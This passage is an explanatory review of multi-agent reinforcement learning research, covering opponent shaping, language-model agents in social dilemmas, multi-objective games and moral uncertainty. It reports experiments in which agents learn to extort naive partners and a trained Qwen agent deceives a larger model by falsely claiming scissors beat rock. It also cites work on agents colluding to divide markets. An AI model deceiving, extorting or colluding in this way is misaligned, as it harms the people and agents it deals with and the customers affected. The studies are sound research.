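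Without such help, current models still have trouble sharing resources. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested frontier models in extended versions of Harvest and Cleanup. The models showed some promise, but none fully resolved either dilemma. One agent in Cleanup reasoned that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". Each agent sees only its own apple rewards, so it may not notice how much those rewards depend on other agents' cleaning.

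*OpenSocialJax* measures how widely the agents share the cleaning by calculating an effective number of cleaners, $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is agent *i*'s share of all the waste cleared. The result is 5 if five agents clear equal amounts and 1 if one agent clears everything.

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) again takes the designer's approach, using an automated research process to write the agents' policies as computer programs. The agents cooperate in Cleanup because their programs are optimised for the whole group. The paper notes that this cooperation isn't an equilibrium for individually rational agents, so an owner could still gain by replacing their agent's program with a selfish one.

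## Repeated dilemmas: learners that anticipate each other, and language-model agents

Contracts and payments resolve a dilemma by changing the agents' rewards. Agents that can't pay each other may still cooperate out of self-interest if they meet repeatedly, because each can respond to how the other behaved before. Ordinary learners rarely learn to cooperate this way. Since 2017, researchers have developed opponent shaping, in which a learner accounts for how its behaviour changes what the other agent learns. They have recently extended it to language models.

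### Why ordinary learners defect

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both agents get −1 if they both cooperate and −2 if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Whatever the other agent does, an agent that cooperates instead of defecting lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2.

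Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. At a discount factor of 0.96, an agent playing against it gets a total of −25 by always cooperating, −48 by always defecting, and about −37 by alternating between the two. An agent that meets tit-for-tat should therefore cooperate, and two agents that play it are in equilibrium. Two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by cooperating alone.

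Ordinary learners usually end up in the second equilibrium. Early in training, both agents move almost at random, so a partner's next move hardly depends on what the agent has just done. Defecting therefore raises an agent's reward by 1 per round and barely lowers its later rewards. When Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of these naive learners, the average reward was −1.98 per round, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection.

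A simplified game shows how reciprocity disappears. Suppose the first agent repays a share *x* of the second's cooperative moves by cooperating in the next round, and otherwise defects. The second agent cooperates with probability *y* in every round. Without discounting, their average payoffs are

$$V_1 = -2 + 2y - xy \qquad\qquad V_2 = -2 - y + 2xy$$

The second agent gains by cooperating more whenever *x* is above 0.5, so if *x* starts at 0.6, it begins learning to cooperate. But the first agent treats *y* as fixed, so repaying appears only to reduce its own reward, and the agent lowers *x*. Once *x* falls below 0.5, the second agent learns to defect.

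### LOLA: anticipating the other's next step

The method that Foerster and colleagues proposed, LOLA, makes the first agent consider the second agent's next learning step. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of the two policies, a naive learner moves $\theta_1$ in the direction that increases $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)$, where $\Delta\theta_2$ is the step that a naive partner would take next:

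$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

This step depends on $\theta_1$, so the first agent can influence it. For small steps, the LOLA update is

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$$

where δ and η are the two agents' step sizes. The first correction is the naive learner's. The second multiplies how much the first agent would gain from a change in its partner's policy by how much its own policy affects the direction of that change.

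In the simplified game, the first agent gains 2 − *x* per unit of *y*, and each unit of *x* adds 2 to the second agent's incentive to raise *y*. The first agent therefore changes *x* in proportion to

$$-y + 2\eta\,(2-x)$$

The naive part, −*y*, is never positive. With η = 1, the whole expression is positive for every *x* and *y* between 0 and 1, so the first agent learns to repay every cooperative move. The second agent then learns to always cooperate, and both agents' rewards approach −1.

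The full game, where each agent's policy depends on both moves in the previous round, gave similar results. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, and Foerster and colleagues classed 81% of the runs as tit-for-tat, compared with 21% for naive learners. When the LOLA agents estimated the gradients from sampled games, they averaged −1.17 per round, and 66% of the runs were classed as tit-for-tat.

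They also paired different learning methods:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA | Second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

An agent earns more with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever of the two its partner uses. Second-order LOLA, which assumes that the partner uses LOLA, brings no further gain. This suggests that two agents using LOLA might be in equilibrium, with neither able to gain by switching to another learning method alone, but the experiments tested very few alternatives.

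Foerster and colleagues also tried the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a 3-by-3 grid. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Naive learners took every coin they could reach, whereas about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour.

### Inconsistency and extortion

LOLA needs the partner's parameters, which a competitor would be unlikely to reveal. An agent can estimate them from the partner's behaviour, but in the Coin Game this reduced the share of collected coins that matched the agent's own colour to about 60%. The update also uses second derivatives, which are noisy when estimated from experience and require a lot of computation for large networks.

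Two LOLA agents also model each other incorrectly, because each treats the other as a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent is updated as if it could shape the other without having to adapt in return. LOLA's extra term can also push agents away from stable outcomes that naive learning would preserve.

Such arrogance is harmful in Chicken. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) tested a version where a crash gives each driver −100 and a driver who dares against one who yields gains only 1. LOLA agents soon learned to dare, which worked against most other learners, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96.

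In the prisoner's dilemma, shaping can lead to extortion, where an agent cooperates just enough to make its partner's cooperation worthwhile. If *x* stays at 0.6 in the simplified game and the second agent always cooperates, the second agent gets −1.8, slightly better than the −2 of mutual defection. The first agent gets −0.6, better than the −1 of full cooperation. However often the second agent cooperates, the first agent's gain over mutual defection is seven times the second's. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies of this kind in 2012. A learner that follows only its own reward learns to cooperate with such a strategy, even though it gains less than the extorting agent.

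### Learning over many of the partner's updates

LOLA looks one step ahead. M-FOS, the method of Lu and colleagues, trains an agent over a hundred of the partner's learning steps. It treats the whole process as a larger game:

1. The two agents play an episode with their current policies.
2. The partner updates its policy by its own learning rule.
3. M-FOS chooses its agent's policy for the next episode.
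4. After many episodes, M-FOS adjusts how it makes these choices, so as to increase the total reward over all of them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning or a genetic algorithm can do the last step, so M-FOS doesn't need the partner's learning rule or second derivatives. It still received both agents' policies as input in the prisoner's dilemma, but only past play in the Coin Game.

Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51, while its partner averaged −2.14, a worse score than mutual defection gives. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until its partner cooperated, then alternated between extorting it and defecting. The partner learned too slowly to keep up. When trained with the genetic algorithm, M-FOS also got −0.73 against LOLA, which got −2.09. With reinforcement learning, M-FOS got −1.03 and LOLA got −1.02, so exploiting LOLA depended on a powerful search.

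Lu and colleagues got two M-FOS agents to cooperate by training them mostly against naive learners at first, then gradually replacing these learners with other M-FOS agents. The two agents averaged a reward of −1.01.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains why this order helps. In its prisoner's dilemma experiments, a learning-aware agent, which could observe naive learners over many episodes, learned to extort them, even if it started by always defecting. When two such extorters then met, neither gave in to the other's extortion, and each did better by cooperating more. A group that contained only learning-aware agents from the start kept defecting, because none of them could see how a naive learner responds to reciprocity. Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate.

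The same account explains LOLA's results. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from the real partner's current policy. After a few simulated steps, this learner still resembles another LOLA agent, which resists extortion, but after many steps it has become easy to extort. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed that two LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead, but tried to extort each other, and both did worse, when they looked 20 steps ahead.

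Their own method, COALA-PG, corrects how a shaping agent assigns credit to its actions. A naive partner usually learns from a batch of parallel games, so an action in one game slightly changes the partner's behaviour in all of them. COALA-PG therefore credits an action with the remaining reward in its own game and with the later rewards in every game of the batch. M-FOS gives too much weight to the current episode. When the researchers trained the same network with each rule in a mixed group, COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other and M-FOS agents defected. COALA-PG agents never saw their partner's parameters and had to infer from its play what kind of learner it was.

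They also tested a two-player version of Cleanup in which each agent can briefly freeze the other. COALA-PG agents that trained only with naive learners got those learners to do most of the cleaning, although the learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by rival methods. After training in a mixed group, COALA-PG agents froze each other less often, shared the cleaning more fairly and earned more than agents trained by the other methods.

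### Advantage Alignment

Shaping can take much less compute if an agent doesn't have to simulate its partner's learning. *LOQA* (2024) assumes that the partner chooses actions according to its Q-values, so an agent can influence the partner by changing what those actions are worth. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reduces this idea to a small change in the usual policy-gradient update.

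An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the average value of the state, so it is positive if the action turns out better than usual. Policy-gradient methods make actions with positive advantages more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the first agent's advantage $A^1_t$ at step *t* with

$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t$$

The sum measures how well recent play has gone for the first agent, $A^2_t$ is its partner's advantage from the current moves, and β sets the strength of the extra term. The effect of that term depends on the two signs:

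| | Current moves help the partner | Current moves hurt the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Recent play went well for the agent | action becomes more likely | action becomes less likely |
| Recent play went badly for the agent | action becomes less likely | action becomes more likely |

Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 1.5 for its partner. If the agent's advantage was 2 in the only earlier round, the new value is −1 + 0.9 × 1.8 × 1.5 = 1.43, and training makes cooperation more likely, so the agent learns to return favours. If the earlier advantage was −2, the new value is −3.43, and training makes cooperation less likely, so the agent learns to retaliate.

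Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA, under a technical condition, and LOQA both contain a similar product of the two agents' advantages. They also prove that the extra term is zero when the agents are in a Nash equilibrium, so it neither disturbs good equilibria nor moves agents out of mutual defection.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents played something close to tit-for-tat. The researchers also used a negotiation game in which two agents each say how much they want of several items. If their requests for an item add up to more than is available, it is divided in proportion to those requests. Both agents do best in the long run if each item goes to the one that values it more. Ordinary learners asked for as much as possible of everything. Learners trained on the sum of both rewards shared well with each other, but selfish learners exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated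 with each other and resisted exploitation by an agent that always asked for the maximum.

In a seven-agent version of Harvest, five copies of the trained agent played with two exploiters. The copies scored 1.63 on a scale where random play gets 0 and a long-trained exploiter gets 1, while the best rival method got 0.94. The 1.63 came from the best of ten training runs, so it doesn't show how reliable the method is.

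### Language models trained on separate rewards

Prompting a language model to act as a seller leaves its parameters and any restraint it acquired in earlier training unchanged. Training the model on the seller's profits changes its parameters and can remove that restraint.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of gemma-2-2b, a small open model, in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. The models chose each move by producing a single token. When each model learned from its own payoffs, both ended up defecting, and each got a payoff of 1 per round.

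The researchers then turned one model into a shaper, which read a running count of past outcomes and updated its parameters only after its partner had learned from five episodes. The shaper got 3.96 per round, close to the maximum, and its partner got 0.10. Giving an ordinary learner a similar summary of past outcomes did not have this effect, so the slower training schedule mattered.

A shaper could also lead its partner to cooperate, but in the prisoner's dilemma the researchers first had to change the shaper's reward so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward. When they instead gave the shaper the sum of both payoffs, it cooperated while its partner defected. They didn't have to change the reward in Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is already the best outcome for both players. Ordinary learners failed to reach that outcome in 90% of runs, while pairs with a shaper reached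 it consistently.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three games. The first was a prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels for the moves, so that the models wouldn't recognise it. The second was a negotiation without messages. In the third, Trust-and-Split, the agents can talk:

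1. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each at 1.
2. Each agent sends one message.
3. Both ask for a number of coins at the same time, and they split the coins in proportion if they ask for more than ten.
4. Both see the hands and the requests before the next round.

If both ask for everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the agent with the losing hand gives up all the coins, the average is 50. Both agents win equally often in the long run, so they do best by telling the truth and taking turns.

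Training on separate rewards produced greedy agents in every game and model family. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models began with some cooperation and lost it. In the two negotiation games, Qwen models briefly improved before becoming greedy, while Llama and Gemma models played poorly from the start. So training clearly made the models greedier in the prisoner's dilemma, but some poor results in the negotiation games don't reflect a loss of cooperation. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents honestly told each other their hands and then asked for all the coins.

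Advantage Alignment restored much of the cooperation in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Piche and colleagues estimated each advantage by comparing games that had the same random events, and sometimes paired the agent with earlier versions of itself. The agents became greedy again without the extra term that Advantage Alignment adds, and in two of the eight training runs they ended up greedy even with it.

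### Unfamiliar and exploitative partners

Agents that cooperate with copies of themselves may do badly with anyone else. Piche and colleagues therefore paired agents from different kinds of training in Trust-and-Split:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
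| Summed rewards | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment loses some efficiency compared with summed rewards, but it protects the agent from greedy partners. It also exploits unconditional cooperators to some extent.

When prompted to reciprocate, an untrained model played similarly to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, but it did not achieve robust cooperation in the two negotiation games, where an agent first has to judge whether a request was fair.

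In a harder test, a new agent trained against a partner whose parameters were frozen. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent began to profit after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so it should get more coins, and the larger model accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result. Both OpenAI models used little reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that stronger settings or later models would be fooled. When the frozen partner was an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

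The method needs both agents' advantages during training, but not afterwards. A company can meet this requirement by training an agent against copies of itself. The successful runs all used Qwen-2.5 models and two-player games. With the same settings, all three runs on another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text.

### Whether aligning each agent aligns the group

*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers can't align AI agents one at a time, because interaction can make a group behave in ways that conflict with human values. Its example is an earthquake in which separate agents act for a charity, two governments and a delivery company. All four clients want aid to arrive, but the charity wants to help the neediest first, each government puts its own citizens first, and the company wants to keep costs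 down. Even if each agent faithfully served the client it represents, the group could deliver aid late or unfairly.

The paper supports this mainly with social science and earlier studies. The prisoner's dilemma gives a stricter argument. In a single round, an agent that perfectly serves its principal's payoff will defect, and two such agents leave both principals worse off than if the agents had cooperated. Piche and colleagues found the same pattern in trained language models. They also mention a real case in which competing web crawlers gathering training data overloaded some small code-hosting sites.

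Each greedy agent served its own principal poorly, earning 27.5 when 41.6 was possible, but replacing only one of them would not have helped. An Advantage Alignment agent gets 26.2 against a greedy partner, slightly less than another greedy agent would. If the partner is still learning, however, a single reciprocating agent can teach it to cooperate. Whether a group needs joint alignment therefore depends partly on whether its members keep learning.

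The experiments also don't test alignment with human values. The researchers trained the models directly on game points, which removed habits that a commercial assistant might keep. Cooperation between agents also isn't always good for people. Carichon and colleagues cite work in which competing agents divided up markets and colluded, which would help the agents' owners at customers' expense.

Much of the disagreement comes from what "aligned" means. The prisoner's dilemma is enough to show that agents can produce a bad result together when each is aligned in the sense of being loyal to one principal. If "aligned" instead means concerned for everyone affected, the agents' objectives conflict much less, but loyal agents can exploit an agent of this kind. The agents trained on summed rewards had this broader concern and got 17.5 against a greedy partner, so a principal who expects to meet greedy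 agents has a reason not to use an agent trained this way.

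## Agents that each have several objectives: multi-objective games

In the games described so far, each agent tries to increase a single number, but the people behind the agents usually care about several things. In a multi-objective game, each agent receives a list of rewards, one for each objective, and its utility function turns the list into a single number. Conflict can arise between an agent's own objectives as well as between agents.

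Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, describe two commuters making the same journey. A taxi costs 20 and has a travel time of 10, while a train costs 5 and has a travel time of 30. If both take the taxi, they share it and pay 10 each.

Suppose a commuter multiplies the cost by a weight *w* and the time by 1 − *w*, and wants the lowest total. The total is 10 + 10*w* for a taxi alone, 10 for a shared taxi and 30 − 25*w* for the train. A commuter with *w* below 0.57 always takes the taxi, and one with *w* above 0.8 always takes the train. Between those weights, a commuter takes the taxi only if the other does. Two commuters with a weight of 0.7 therefore have two equilibria, sharing a taxi (10 each) and both taking the train (12.5 each), and both prefer the taxi. If one of them runs short of money and her weight rises to 0.9, she takes the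 train. The other then takes it too, although his weights haven't changed.

### Whose rewards and whose utility

The survey by Rădulescu and colleagues sorts these problems by whether the agents all receive the same list of rewards and by whose utility counts. The table gives an example of each kind and a suitable type of solution.

| | One utility for the whole team | Each agent has its own utility | A designer weighs up the agents' utilities |
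|---|---|---|---|
| Same rewards for all | a company's agents: coverage set | friends choosing a holiday: equilibrium, stable coalitions, or negotiation over a coverage set | planning road maintenance: mechanism design |
| Separate rewards | ruled out | commuters: equilibrium or stable coalitions | auctions: mechanism design |

The survey rules out one combination because agents with different rewards get different utilities even if they share a utility function.

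A coverage set is a set of policies that includes an optimal policy for every utility function the users might have. A team whose members share one utility function can compute this set before that function is known, then pick a policy from the set once it is.

Agents that receive the same list of rewards can still conflict if they value those rewards differently. Friends who go on holiday together get the same price, hours of sunshine and number of museums nearby, but one may care most about the price and another about the museums. They can look for an agreement that nobody wants to break, or compute a coverage set and negotiate over it, provided that everyone is bound by the result. Separate rewards make this harder because a joint policy can be Pareto-efficient for one agent but not for another, whereas agents with shared rewards all agree on which policies are efficient.

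Agents that care about fairness can shorten the list of options further. If each objective is one agent's reward, they can compare two outcomes by the reward of the worst-off agent, the total for the two worst-off, and so on. An outcome of (3, 3) gives totals of 3 and 6, while (5, 1) gives 1 and 6, so they can drop (5, 1). This test, called Lorenz dominance, works only if the agents' rewards are comparable. It also leaves many choices open, including the one between the efficient routes A, B and C in the car example.

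Agents with several objectives may be unable to form stable coalitions. Suppose agents form groups in which every member receives the same rewards. With one objective, the agents can always divide into groups so that no set of agents would all rather leave and form a new one. Igarashi and Roijers proved in 2017 that such a division may not exist with just two objectives, even if the agents' weights on those objectives differ by an arbitrarily small amount. Negotiations could then go on forever, with agents repeatedly switching groups.

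In mechanism design, whoever is responsible for the whole system sets up payments so that no agent gains by lying about its preferences. In a tender for road maintenance, for example, a public authority wants low costs and short traffic delays, but only the contractors know their costs. Suitable payments exist for every weighting of cost against delay, so the authority can see the options before it chooses the weights. The method usually requires near-optimal plans and agents that can state their preferences exactly, which people often can't do.

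### Average utility or utility of the average

When outcomes vary, there are two ways to apply a utility function *u* to a list of returns **G**:

$$\text{average utility: } \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})] \qquad\qquad \text{utility of the average: } u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}])$$

Expected scalarised returns (ESR) are the average utility of the possible outcomes, while scalarised expected returns (SER) are the utility of the average outcome. Suppose a lottery gives rewards of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and utility is the product of the two rewards. Each outcome has a utility of 0, so the ESR is 0. The average outcome is (2, 2), so the SER is 4. If utility is instead the sum of the squared rewards, the ESR is 16 and the SER is 8. The two are always equal when utility is a weighted sum of the rewards.

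The right choice depends on how the user benefits from the policy. A commuter with a monthly budget who must arrive on time on at least 75% of days cares about averages over the month, while one who can't be late on any day cares about each trip. According to the survey, game theorists have mostly used average utility, and reinforcement learning researchers have mostly used the utility of the average.

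### A game without an equilibrium

Every finite game with ordinary payoffs has a Nash equilibrium if the players can randomise. This is also true of multi-objective games if the players maximise average utility, because each list of rewards can be replaced by its utility before play begins. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games*, show that it can fail when players maximise the utility of the average. In their game, both players receive the same two rewards:

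| | Second player: left | Second player: middle | Second player: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player: left | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| First player: middle | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| First player: right | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

If the average rewards are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the players' utilities are

$$u_1 = p_1^2 + p_2^2 \qquad\qquad u_2 = p_1\,p_2$$

The first player, the unbalancer, wants the rewards to be as unequal as possible, and the second, the balancer, wants them to be equal.

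The two rewards always add up to 4, so the average outcome is (2 + *d*, 2 − *d*) for some number *d*. The utilities then become

$$u_1 = 8 + 2d^2 \qquad\qquad u_2 = 4 - d^2$$

Each player adds 1 to *d* by playing left, subtracts 1 by playing right and leaves it unchanged by playing middle. Randomising lets a player add any amount between −1 and 1 on average.

If *d* isn't zero, the balancer can cancel out whatever the unbalancer adds, which raises the balancer's utility to 4. If *d* is zero, the unbalancer can always move it at least 1 away from zero by playing only left or only right, which raises the unbalancer's utility from 8 to at least 10. One of the players can therefore always gain by changing strategy, so there is no equilibrium. The players' interests are completely opposed, even though they receive identical rewards.

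Nash's theorem doesn't apply here because a random mixture of actions can be worse for a player than any of those actions alone. When the balancer plays middle, the unbalancer gets a utility of 10 from either left or right. Choosing between them with equal probability gives an average payoff of (2, 2), which has a utility of only 8. If the players maximise average utility instead, the mixture still gives the unbalancer 10. The game then has an equilibrium in which the balancer plays middle and the unbalancer plays left or right with equal probability, with average utilities of 3 for the balancer and 10 for the unbalancer.

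*On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs*, a 2021 follow-up, aims to find restrictions on utility functions that guarantee an equilibrium. It also concludes that, with nonlinear utilities, the two methods can give different numbers of equilibria and may share none.

A shared signal can sometimes restore stability. Suppose the balancer's instruction is always to play middle, and the unbalancer's is either left or right, with equal probability. After either instruction, the unbalancer expects 10 and can't do better, while the balancer averages (2, 2), its favourite outcome. This works only if the unbalancer judges each instruction separately. If it averages over both instructions, it expects (2, 2), so it would rather ignore the signal and always play left.

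### What learners do

Rădulescu and colleagues also had two learners play this game 10,000 times in each of 100 runs. Each learner estimated the list of rewards for each of its actions and chose the mixture of actions with the highest utility. Without a signal, the learners never settled and kept switching among a few pairs of actions. They most often played the three pairs that give (2, 2), so the balancer often got the outcome it wanted.

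In a further experiment, a signal told the unbalancer to play left three times out of four and right otherwise. When the learners judged each instruction separately, they explored other actions but returned to the recommended ones. The balancer could have raised its utility from 3.75 to 4 by mixing middle and right equally, but the paper's definition of a correlated equilibrium covers only switches to a single other action. When the learners averaged over all the instructions, they drifted away from them. In another game, which does have equilibria, learners without a signal reached one about 95% of the time. The cycling therefore seems to come from the game rather than from a poor learning method, although all the games had two players and a single state.

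*MOMAland* (Felten, Ucak and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first standard collection of test environments for learners with several objectives. Its 13 environments include drones that must stay close to a target but far from each other, walking robots that must carry a package quickly without shaking it, and several board games.

In one environment, 4,200 drivers each learn separately which of three routes to take through a road network. When the drivers cared only about time, they all took the same route and the average travel time was 18. When they gave at least half of the weight to cost, they split between the other two routes and the average fell to 15, the best possible. The second objective reduced the average only because the cost was a toll designed to make drivers account for the delay they cause others. Without such a toll, there is no reason to expect a second objective to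 reduce conflict.

In a second environment, tourists choose a section of beach and care about both crowding and the mix of visitors. They did better when each learned from the whole beach's rewards instead of those of their own section. Their scores were higher during early random exploration than later, so learning made the group worse off.

The experiments with separate rewards don't test the hardest cases. Felten and colleagues gave every agent a known weighted sum of its objectives as its utility, which turns the problem into an ordinary game. They say there are few methods for separate rewards when the utility functions are unknown, and hardly any established ways to evaluate the results.

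### Results from 2025 and 2026

Lin, He and colleagues (2025) study Markov games in which the weights agents place on their objectives may be unknown during training, in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*. They use the Pareto-Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve one of its objectives by changing its own policy without worsening another of its objectives. They prove that every finite multi-objective Markov game has such an equilibrium, and that these equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria that result when each agent maximizes a weighted sum of its objectives with positive weights. Existing algorithms for ordinary Markov games can therefore find them.

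This doesn't contradict the game without an equilibrium, where the utilities aren't weighted sums. In that game, every pair of strategies is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, because one reward can rise only if the other falls. The concept guarantees a solution by not specifying how to trade off the rewards, so it can't resolve the conflict between the unbalancer and the balancer.

Lin and colleagues also propose a general method for games in which the weights become known only after the agents have gathered their experience. Traffic lights are one example, since they must balance total traffic flow against fairness between queues, and the right balance differs between peak and off-peak hours. The method has two stages:

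1. The agents explore together, with a common reward for visiting situations they know little about. They don't use any weights.
2. When someone supplies weights for every agent, the system computes a Nash equilibrium from what the agents have learned.

The same exploration data can be used for any weights chosen later. However, the method guarantees only that no agent can improve all of its objectives by more than a small amount, so an agent might still gain a lot on one objective without doing worse on the others. The method also assumes that a program can find exact Nash equilibria, which is hard in general, so the guarantee limits the experience the agents need but not the computation.

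Separate weights can also help a team divide its work. In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by Xia and Herrmann (2026), a user sets the weights for the team, and each agent learns its own weights over the same objectives. For each objective, the method estimates an agent's contribution by varying that agent's action while holding the others' actions fixed. It then adjusts the agent's weights according to how the resulting policy update affects the score the whole team shares. Xia and Herrmann report that, in a simulated particle world, the method found better sets of trade-offs than earlier methods and did best when the weights could change with the situation.

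### When to keep objectives apart

If the users know their weights before training and a weighted sum describes what they want, a designer loses nothing by combining the rewards at the start. The survey by Rădulescu and colleagues describes three situations where this is a bad idea:

- The weights may change. If the objectives are goods that the agents will sell, market prices can move before training ends, and a coverage set lets the agents respond without starting again.
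- The users can't state their weights. A patient may be unable to say how much risk of side effects a better chance of a cure is worth, but may still be able to choose between actual treatments.
- The utility is known but nonlinear, and combining the rewards first would make the problem too hard to solve.

Fixed weights can also miss the best policy. Suppose three policies give rewards of (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5), and the user's utility is the product of the two rewards. If each run counts separately, the third policy is best, with a utility of 2.25 compared with 0 for the others. But no weights that add up to 1 select it, because its weighted sum is always 1.5 and the better of the other two scores at least 2. If only the average over runs counts, the user can alternate between the first two policies and get (2, 2), which has a utility of 4. The designer then needs to store only policies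 that are best for some set of weights, as long as the user can switch between them.

Coverage sets can become very large, especially with many agents. A set that covers only weighted sums usually grows much more slowly than one that covers every utility function that increases with each reward. If the agents have separate rewards, each may also need a different set for every way the others might behave.

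Waiting for the users' preferences creates another problem when the users compete. A single user has every reason to tell an agent what they want, but a user in a negotiation may do better by hiding how much they care about price, and the other side's agent may try to infer it from their behaviour. As of 2024, Felten and colleagues knew of no work on agents that learn their users' preferences while learning to act against each other.

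## One agent acting for several moral theories or several people

An agent with a single owner can have conflicting reward functions if the owner is unsure what is morally right. The owner might think it 60% likely that only an action's consequences matter, and 40% likely that some actions are wrong whatever their consequences. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) gave each moral theory its own reward function and looked for a fair way to combine them in one agent. An agent that acts for several people faces a similar conflict, but those people may also disagree about the facts.

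### Trolley problems on a grid

Choiceworthiness is the score that a moral theory gives to an action and its immediate result. It serves as the reward, so each theory also has Q-values, which are the expected total choiceworthiness of each action. The agent has a credence in each theory, which is a probability that the theory is correct. The designer sets the credences in these experiments, and they add up to 1.

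Ecoffet and Lehman's grid worlds are versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley is heading for *X* people, and the agent can reach a switch in time to divert it onto a track where one person is standing. Under utilitarianism, actions are judged by their effect on everyone's well-being, so here everyone who is harmed counts. Under deontology, actions are judged by rules, and here only harm that the agent causes counts.

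| | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −*X* |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |

The simplest procedure is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The agent multiplies each theory's score by its credence in that theory, adds the results, and learns from the total as an ordinary reward. With equal credences, diverting the trolley scores −1 and doing nothing scores −*X*/2, so the agent diverts it when *X* is more than 2. This works well when the theories share a scale, as two versions of utilitarianism might if both count people harmed. The agent then responds to how much is at stake and can choose compromises.

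Adding up the theories' scores fails when the scale is arbitrary. If deontology's score for diverting is −10 instead of −1, its ranking of the options stays the same, but the agent now diverts only when *X* is more than 11. Nobody can say how many injured people equal one broken rule. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore follow the philosopher William MacAskill, who proposed adding up scores only for theories that are comparable and using another procedure for the rest.

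### Nash voting

For theories without a common scale, Ecoffet and Lehman adopt a principle of proportional say. A theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of its numbers. In Nash voting, each theory has a subagent with the same budget of votes for the whole episode:

1. At each step, every subagent casts votes for or against each action, in any amounts it chooses.
2. The system multiplies the votes by the theories' credences, and the agent takes the action with the highest total.
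3. The system subtracts the votes each subagent has cast from its budget. If a subagent overspends, the system scales its votes down to what it has left.
4. Each subagent learns to vote in the way that brings its own theory the most choiceworthiness.

The method takes its name from the Nash equilibrium that the subagents are meant to reach.

Credences multiply the votes rather than the budgets because otherwise dividing a theory into variants could increase its total votes. Suppose casting n votes uses n² of a theory's budget, so a budget of 0.6 allows √0.6 ≈ 0.77 votes and a budget of 0.4 allows 0.63. If the budgets matched the credences, utilitarianism with a credence of 60% would beat deontology with 40%, by about 55% of the votes to 45%. But if deontology were divided into two variants with credences of 20% each, the two would have 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes between them and win, although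 their preferences are exactly the same as the undivided theory's.

Under Nash voting, subagents can adjust their votes to the stakes when the agent faces several decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman ran two trolley problems in one episode without refilling the voting budgets. The agent did not know how many people the second trolley would threaten. When little was at stake in the first problem, the subagents learned to save votes for the second.

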